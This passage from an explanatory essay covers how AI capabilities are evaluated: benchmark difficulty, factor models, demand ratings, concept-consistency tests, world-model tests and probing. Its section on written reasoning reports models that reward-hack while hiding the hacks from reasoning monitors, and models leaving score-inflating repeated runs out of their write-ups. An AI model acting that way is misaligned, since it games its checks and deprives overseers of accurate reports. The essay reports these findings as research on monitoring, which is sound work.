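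Two benchmarks of the same ability can also show different gaps between the same models because one has harder questions. Suppose two models both get 90% of easy questions right, but one gets 60% of hard questions right and the other gets 30%. They score 87% and 84% on a benchmark where 90% of the questions are easy, but 75% and 60% on one where half are hard.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was in 25 popular benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's distribution of difficulty with an even spread from its easiest question to its hardest. In 10 of the 25, questions would have to shift in difficulty by an average of at least a tenth of that range to be evenly spread. Sun and colleagues also show that if a benchmark has no questions in some range of difficulty, a model can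 improve throughout that range without its score changing, however often evaluators repeat the test.

Sun and colleagues propose an even spread of difficulty only for cases where nobody knows which difficulties matter. A company that handles mostly simple customer questions should prefer a benchmark of mostly simple questions. The researchers' calculation also puts every question on a single scale of difficulty, so it assumes that a question hard for one model is also hard for others of similar ability.

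Saturation limits any study of this kind, because benchmarks that don't separate models can't show how their abilities differ. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. However, its measure requires larger differences between models than usual, because it treats a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. A benchmark of 10,000 questions counts as 100, which makes the standard error ten times as large. Some of the larger benchmarks may still separate the top models by ordinary standards.

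### Models with a few hidden abilities

If scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, a few underlying abilities might explain most of the pattern. Psychologists developed latent-factor models to study this possibility in people. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, and L is a table of weights showing how much each benchmark depends on each ability. The term e contains an error for each benchmark, which covers anything peculiar to that benchmark, such as confusing instructions.

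Suppose there are two abilities, calculation and reading, and three benchmarks. Abilities and scores are measured relative to the average model, so 0 means average. Model A is one unit above average at calculation and average at reading, and Model B is the reverse. The table leaves out the errors.

| Benchmark | Weight on calculation | Weight on reading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
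| Sums | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Comprehension | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Word problems | 6 | 6 | +6 | +6 |

The other two benchmarks show that the models tie on word problems for different reasons. If Model A had scored +20 on word problems, its score would have been 14 points higher than the equation predicts. An evaluator might then check whether the word problems had leaked into its training data.

In practice, researchers see only the scores and must estimate both the weights and the abilities, and different pairs of abilities can fit the same scores. The table fits equally well if calculation and reading are replaced by "general ability" (calculation plus reading) and "leaning towards calculation" (calculation minus reading). The score for sums is then 5 times the first plus 5 times the second, comprehension is 5 times the first minus 5 times the second, and word problems are 6 times the first.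 Both pairs give identical predictions, so finding a factor and naming it doesn't show that anything inside the model corresponds to it.

### What factor models and scaling laws leave out

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor models of AI leave out model size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, but for language models it predicts scores so well that a supposed ability may be little more than a proxy for size. For example, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor across 591 models. They called this factor "artificial general ability", and it rose with parameter count.

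The simplest scaling laws predict a benchmark score from the logarithm of a model's size or training computation. Ruan and colleagues (2024) refined this approach by first compressing many benchmark scores into a few components. They found the components with principal component analysis, which has no error term, so the effect of a benchmark's confusing instructions can end up in the estimated abilities.

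Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. A language model's size influences its hidden abilities, these abilities determine its scores through an S-shaped curve, and each benchmark has its own error. The data were the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because earlier language models did worse on them than people did.

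An ordinary factor model found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzle sets shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns regards the disappearance of the dominant factor as an advantage of the new model. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the curve rather than the treatment of size. The structured model's main factors also still correlated with size.

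Kearns estimated the abilities from 18 puzzle sets and used them to predict scores on the remaining one. Kearns estimated the weights for that set from the lowest 80% of its scores, then predicted the highest 20%. The table shows the average squared error on the transformed scale Kearns used.

| Method | All 19 puzzle sets | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
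| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Both methods that use other scores clearly beat size alone. The structured model's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method is much less certain. It was better on 12 of the 19 sets, and if the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance about 18% of the time. Kearns found no statistically significant difference, and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single set, "temporal sequences". The test predicted stronger models' scores using weaker models' scores on the same puzzles, so it isn't evidence about how models will do on a kind of puzzle that nobody has tried.

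### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) analyze what each question demands. If two questions demand the same things, a model that can answer one should usually be able to answer the other, even if they come from different benchmarks.

The first step is to write 18 rubrics, each rating one demand that a question makes from 0 to 5 or above, with example questions for every level. Eleven cover mental skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and "volume" reflects how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each question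 also gets a separate score for how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% when there are four options.

GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and fitted curves showing how each model's success rate fell as a demand rose. When plotting one demand, they left out questions on which another demand was higher. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding many hard questions would lower the model's average score but should barely change its ability estimate, because the curve already accounts for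 difficulty.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, for each model. It used a question's 19 ratings to predict the probability that the model would answer correctly. The main predictions therefore did not use the readable list of 18 abilities, though both come from the same ratings.

They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The other used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the average AUC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

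| Held back from the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

An AUC of 0.747 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor assigns the first a higher probability of success about 75% of the time. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction would score 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success. On new benchmarks, the predictor's probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama and 11 for embeddings.

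Predictions based on the demand ratings clearly carried over to new benchmarks better than those based on the text. But predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, got much worse, with AUC falling from 0.853 to 0.710. For GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues suspect there were too few questions hard enough for the best models. This shortage would be a bigger problem for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than o1.

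It is also unclear how much the separate scales contribute. Six of them predicted about as well as all of them, and no baseline used a single rating of each question's overall difficulty. If such a rating did nearly as well, the method would still be useful for prediction, but its success would be weaker evidence that models have 18 distinct abilities.

### Prediction without a mechanism

In this study, "out of distribution" refers to the predictor's training data, not the language model's. A held-back benchmark was new to the random forest, but o1 may have seen its questions in training. The results show that people can partly predict where a model will succeed on another benchmark, but not that the model can handle unfamiliar questions.

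Being able to predict which questions a model will answer correctly also doesn't show that the model is capable or understands them. Babbage-002, the weakest of the 15 models, answered only 10% of the questions correctly, yet the demand-based predictor reached an AUC of 0.786 on it for random questions.

People can predict a system well without knowing how it works, as Babylonian astronomers did when they predicted eclipses from repeating cycles. Such predictions are enough for many practical decisions. A company could use the predictor to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a person, and check every week whether the predictions were still accurate. It would have to repeat the tests for each new model, since validity depends on the system as well as the test.

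A good profile might help detect a system that retrieves answers, such as LOOK-UP, the imaginary table of falling distances. A question about a 2.5-second fall requires the same physics as one about a 2-second fall, so both would get the same ratings for knowledge and reasoning, although LOOK-UP can answer only the 2-second question. Their atypicality ratings might differ. If a system's success depended almost entirely on atypicality and hardly at all on the other demands, that would be good evidence that it was retrieving answers. However, unusual questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection also tended to be more demanding in other ways, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Evaluators could address this by writing pairs of questions that differ only in how familiar they are.

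Defenders of an ability-based account could accept a profile as evidence of understanding without looking inside the model if it met two conditions. The model would have to succeed on nearly all questions below a certain level of demand, including new kinds of question, and its remaining failures would need an ordinary explanation, such as the question being too hard. A score of 4.3 is weak evidence that a model meets the first condition, because it marks the level at which the model fails half the time.

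The second condition is harder to check with averages. In the earlier haiku example, a model rejected correct poems if they were about machines. Judging those poems takes no more skill than judging others, so a predictor based on demands would assign a high probability to the model judging them correctly. If such poems were rare, these mistakes would barely change the average probability error. An evaluator would learn more by checking whether the easy questions that the model unexpectedly failed had something in common.

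## Experiments on whether a model's answers agree with each other

Someone who understands what a haiku is can usually define one, recognise one, write one and judge their own attempt. If a model defines a haiku correctly and then writes a poem that breaks the definition, a benchmark that tests only definitions would miss the failure. Evaluators can detect it by asking several questions about the same concept, even if each is of a familiar kind.

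Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. A person who thinks haiku have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define and write them that way and approve of the result. Their answers agree with each other but are all wrong, so an evaluator has to check whether answers are correct as well as whether they agree.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models fail to use concepts they can define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

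The full experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers accepted 94.2% of the definitions. They then looked at how the models did on three tasks, counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly:

- Classification: deciding whether an example is an instance of the concept. Some literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled 40 Reddit posts for biases.
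- Generation: producing an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a literary example about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- Editing: changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates on the yes-or-no classification task, where guessing at random gets half the questions wrong, so that a score of 1 means chance performance. They didn't double the error rates on the other two tasks, which have no such chance level. The table gives the doubled classification score and the plain error rates for all three tasks.

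| Model | Classification score (doubled) | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
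| All | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the error rate on classification is reasonable for comparing a model with guesswork, but it makes classification look like the hardest task even though the models made the fewest errors on it. The conference version of the study gives a doubled rate of 0.44 for all models together, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55. PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks* reported that models "fail catastrophically" at applying what they know. The models answered 72.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is poor for models that can define the concept but clearly better than guessing.

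### Which failures suggest misunderstanding

Error rates differ widely between subjects. For generation, the seven models' error rates average 71% in game theory and 16% in psychological biases. For classification, game theory has the lower error rate, at about 21% compared with 35% for psychological biases.

Both of the high figures have explanations other than misunderstanding. The game theory prompts could ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A person who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake filling in the table. One condition on the list is impossible to meet as worded, because it asks for a symmetric game in which all the payoffs of both players are different. Swapping the players' moves in a symmetric game also swaps their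 payoffs, so every number in one player's payoffs must appear in the other's. The impossible condition affects only one of the nine concepts, though, and Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed on all the game theory concepts they had defined correctly.

For the biases, three psychologists judged each post, and the majority view counted as the right answer. Whether someone complaining about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so experts may disagree with each other about some of the posts the models got wrong.

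Simpler failures are more worrying because it is hard to blame them on the answer key or difficult arithmetic. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a wrong answer, though any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, which makes the rates hard to interpret. Many students can recite a definition that they can't apply. A keystone set has to catch every human misunderstanding, so a concept's definition isn't a keystone set if some people can give it without being able to use the concept. In that case, the models' failures to apply the concept would still be mistakes, but they wouldn't be potemkins in the strict sense.

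One of the researchers' two replies is that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes, with examples in an appendix. Some of these are convincing, but the researchers chose them to illustrate mistakes that people typically wouldn't make, so the examples can't show how often people would fail on the whole set.

They also replied with a simulation that used larger keystone sets, in which a model had to define a concept and correctly classify up to four examples. They then credited the model with understanding if it answered ten further classification questions correctly. The share credited with understanding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the definition and four examples, which they call a modest gain.

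However, getting all ten right is a strict requirement. A model with an 85% chance of getting each question right, independently, would get all ten right about 20% of the time. At 91%, it would do so 39% of the time. Even a careful person who gets one question in twenty wrong would pass only 60% of the time. The simulation shows that answering a few questions correctly doesn't guarantee answering the next ten correctly, but without human results it doesn't show that this is unique to models.

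A human control group would be inexpensive to run. If people who could define the concepts got 5% of the classification questions wrong, most of the models' 27.5% error rate would still need explaining, but much less of it would if people got 20% wrong.

### Models judging their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers agree with each other. Each model produced five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether each one was an instance of the concept. They tested nine models, adding OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and again multiplied the rate of disagreement by two.

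The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, whose answers contradicted each other 1.5% of the time, to 0.64 for GPT-4o, whose answers did so 32% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than if a coin toss had decided each judgment of its own examples.

This test needs no answer key, so it avoids the dispute about Reddit posts, but it can't detect consistent mistakes. Qwen2-VL made the most errors on classification and generation, yet contradicted itself only 6.5% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. The evidence is strong for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the other seven models contradicted themselves less than 10% of the time. Those models may have misunderstood concepts consistently, or they may have chosen textbook examples that were easy to judge.

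### The automated "lower bound"

Another experiment started from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five new questions about the same concept and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then graded the answers in separate prompts. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever the model rejected an answer it had tried to get right or accepted one it had tried to get wrong. Overall, this happened about 31% of the time, for a doubled rate of 0.62.

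| Model | Disagreement about its own examples | Unexpected grades for its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |

DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini, the three models that reason at length before answering, were nearly consistent about their own examples but much less consistent about their own answers. If both tests measured a general tendency to hold conflicting ideas, models that did badly on one should do badly on the other. The correlation between the two tests across the nine models is about −0.5. With so few models this could easily be chance, but it does not support a common cause.

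One possible explanation is that each model answered questions it had generated itself. The prompt called for questions that would test whether someone truly understands the concept, and a model that generates harder questions is more likely to answer them incorrectly. The instruction to grade an answer as correct only if all of its reasoning was correct also makes answers more likely to be marked wrong.

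Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either error shows misunderstanding. The method misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer, so the true rate should be higher.

This argument assumes that every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept, which one of the paper's examples makes doubtful. Claude correctly described second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then made up a case in which one person's father and the other person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, and later rejected that answer. The answer was right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. Claude may misunderstand cousins, or it may have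 miscounted the generations once, and the method counts either as a potemkin.

The score also depends on how well a model spots planted mistakes. A model that approved all its honest answers but missed 62% of an equal number of planted mistakes would score 0.62, even though its only weakness was spotting subtle errors. And if a planted "mistake" left the answer correct, a model that rightly approved it would count as failing. So 0.62 is a fair measure of how often these models' grades conflicted with their own work, but it isn't a lower bound on how often they misunderstood a concept.

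Nobody seems to have published a replication on 2026 models, which are far stronger than these nine. The classification and generation rates may well be much lower now, especially on the game theory tasks that required careful construction. Results on the self-grading test are harder to predict, since a stronger model would also write harder questions and subtler mistakes.

### What a map should allow

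Researchers can avoid arguments about answer keys by choosing a subject with exact rules. They can then test, from a model's answers alone, whether it behaves as if it had a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of what it predicts.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

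On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. At nearly every step, each model's top-ranked next turn was legal. Alone, these results would suggest that the models had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model is tracking the board. Players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Completely different positions allow the same next move, and only a long series of moves would reveal the difference.

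The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, makes this precise. It applies to any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the taxi example, a state is the current intersection and the destination. Let W(q) be the set of all continuations valid from state q. Under the theorem, W(q₁) and W(q₂) differ whenever q₁ and q₂ are different states, provided the description of the system contains no redundant states. Two routes therefore allow exactly the same continuations if and only if they lead to the same state.

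Vafa and colleagues turned each half of this into a test:

- Compression: take two routes that lead to the same state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: take two routes that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are valid from one state and not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after one route and rejects after the other. (A separate precision score checks whether the differences that the model's outputs imply are real.)

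They also tested detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
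| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

With 1% detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The shortest training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so if the test routes were similar, only about a third of them would have contained any detour. Apparently, most routes that contained even one detour became invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street map from the routes generated by the model trained on random walks. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have had to pass over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors in otherwise correct routes don't explain the model's map.

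### What the detours show

How well the models handled detours depended heavily on their training data. The shortest-path training data contained no wrong turns, so detours were out of distribution for the models trained on it. The random-route data contained all sorts of odd turns, and the model trained on it handled most detours, even though its implied map was incoherent and it failed half of the compression tests. An incoherent map therefore isn't enough to predict that a model will fail at a particular task.

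The distinction test may also be unfair to the models trained on shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted only if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. A model that has learned to imitate efficient drivers should give a pointless turn a very low probability even if it represents the street correctly. The compression test has a different weakness, because a model can fail on a pair of routes when a single turn has a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and tests models with adversarially chosen sequences instead. The detour results don't depend on the threshold, and they are bad enough on their own to show that two of the models lacked a usable map.

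Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same contrast. One trained on championship games failed most compression tests and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. Another, trained on randomly generated games, did well on both. Experts' games, like shortest routes, cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shape of their orbits without knowing the mechanism behind them. Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

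Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe to test how the model generalises from a little new information. The probe involves briefly training copies of the model on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the true state of the system (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A model that represents orbits in those terms should treat similar states similarly, whatever the new task.

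When this model had to extrapolate, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison system that received the true state directly.

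Software that searches for a formula will return something odd for any set of predictions that follows no simple law, so the strange formulas shouldn't be taken as the laws of gravity the model learned. The main simulation also made part of the task nearly impossible. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, just as a marble and a bowling ball fall together in a vacuum. The force does depend on that mass, so a model given only positions can't work out the force's size.

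This objection mostly does not apply to two of the other experiments. In one, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. The model still predicted the forces badly. In the other, they trained a new model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the ratio of the masses can be worked out from the paths. The recovered formula was still wrong, with force falling off exponentially with distance.

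It is less clear that the model should have learned Newton's laws. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict everything in the training data. A model that learned these ellipses would understand something real about orbits but would not need to represent forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can only compare a model with a candidate theory that the researchers specify.

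They found a similar shortcut in Othello. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves as the true one. The model had recovered only as much of the board as its original task required. Models that treated the true board as the relevant state did better on new tasks, such as saying which colour had more pieces.

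### Whether the design was to blame

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, and it never fully learned which bins were close together. This made it hard for the model to learn the law of gravity, which depends on distance.

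Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long record of past positions to draw on, the model learned to fit ellipses, like Kepler. When they restricted it to the immediate past, they report, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. A standard approximation shows why the restriction matters:

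r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, a is its acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a model given only two has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This is good evidence that the failure wasn't inevitable for this type of network. But the researchers chose the restriction because they knew that Newton's laws work this way, so the model had help that Newton didn't. Their data were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in the original study, the model would need at least three positions to determine the acceleration, instead of two.

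### From small models to large ones

The taxi and orbit models had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained only on directions or coordinates. Large language models are trained on text that states Newton's laws, as well as many worked examples and programs that simulate orbits. The small models' failure rates are therefore almost no evidence of how a current commercial model would do on a physics problem.

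These failures can occur in models of any size, because training to predict the next item rewards a model only for distinctions that improve its predictions. If the training data rarely require it to tell two states apart, it can score very well while confusing them. Large models learn from much more varied data, which may help, as training on random routes did for the taxi model. But outsiders usually can't check which distinctions those data require.

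In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave general-purpose language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The statement "B is two seats away from C" puts B and C at the ends and A in the middle, which leaves the same two arrangements as "A is in seat 2". Any further statement compatible with one must therefore be compatible with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information for a single answer. But it passed the compression test only 21% of the time, so its answers about what could follow two equivalent sets of statements usually conflicted. The best score on this test was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

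The seating-puzzle experiment used only 100 samples, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. It still shows that a general-purpose model can have the same gap as the taxi models on a puzzle with just six possible arrangements. That is few enough for an evaluator to list every state and run the same test on a current model in an afternoon.

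## Methods for finding what a model computes internally

Different computations can give identical answers. One program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2 and always gets the same result. A third, which looks up the answer in a table that ends at n = 100, will match them up to that point and then fail, as LOOK-UP did when given a 2.5-second fall. Anyone who read the programs could predict the failure.

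A language model's internal activity is hard to interpret because it consists of many unlabelled numbers. As the model processes a text, each layer of the network uses weights that stay fixed after training to produce a list of numbers for each token. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model by current standards, has 28 layers that each produce 1,536 numbers per token, or about 43,000 in total. Researchers have several ways of working out what these numbers mean. The model's own account of its work is the easiest evidence to get, but also the weakest.

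### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often helps them reach the answer. A model has a limited number of layers to produce each token, so it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The text can also contain information that the final answer leaves out. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, the models noted in their reasoning that repeated runs would inflate their scores, but barely mentioned this in their write-ups.

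A model's account of its method can be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from how it learned to add.

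A model can also write correct steps and then ignore them. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) took written solutions to GSM8K problems that three small models had solved, changed some of the numbers, and had the models answer from the altered text. When every number except the final result was wrong, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 100% of the time. When the steps were right but the final result was wrong, it answered correctly only 8% of the time, and usually copied the wrong number. With the ending removed, it answered correctly 40% of the time, so it could sometimes finish the calculation itself but copied a number when one was available.

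Liu also found that when the models got a problem wrong without any tampering, their answer matched the last number in their working 90.5% to 95.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the same match would occur if a model did the calculation in its written working, made a mistake there, and copied the result into its answer. Liu makes no claim about what the models compute while writing the steps. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rejected most of the planted wrong numbers, so the copying may be mainly a weakness of very small models.

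Training can make written reasoning less informative. Developers penalise reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In a small training run unconnected to any product, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, which on its own would have suggested that hacking was declining. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46.

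In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even without such a penalty, newer models may write down less of what they compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. For those problems, evaluators can read only the model's internal activity.

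### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · x + b)

A probe computes a probability as σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of numbers at one place in the network, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If x is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, then w · x + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 82%. To find w and b, researchers record x for inputs whose correct labels they know, then adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

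A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that identifies each word's part of speech, the researchers create a control task by giving every word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. The model can't have represented these labels, because the researchers invented them afterwards, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. A small neural network probe got about 97% on parts of speech, but also about 93% on the random labels. A linear probe did equally well on parts of speech but got only about 71% on the random labels, so its success is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

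Control tasks don't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. If a model is given "Anna has twelve pens", a probe could probably find that Anna is likely to be female and that twelve is even, but neither fact affects what the pens cost. A probe for a correct formula could likewise succeed on a model that answers by some other method. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

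### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers did both. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Only about 0.01% of the trained network's top predictions were illegal moves.

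They then trained probes to identify the contents of each square. Linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But in 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked very well when trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. So when a probe fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong categories.

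Li and colleagues intervened by altering the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. A different board allows different moves, so if the network used this representation, its predictions should change to match. The predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have seen in training.

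This is strong evidence that the network used an internal board to choose its moves, but it does not show how the network worked out the board. A 2024 analysis, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", found many neurons that implement narrow rules about particular squares and moves. Many such rules can together keep track of a board, so the findings are compatible. But a network that relies on such rules might track the board badly in positions where few of them apply, and checking a sample of ordinary games might not reveal this.

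### Activation patching

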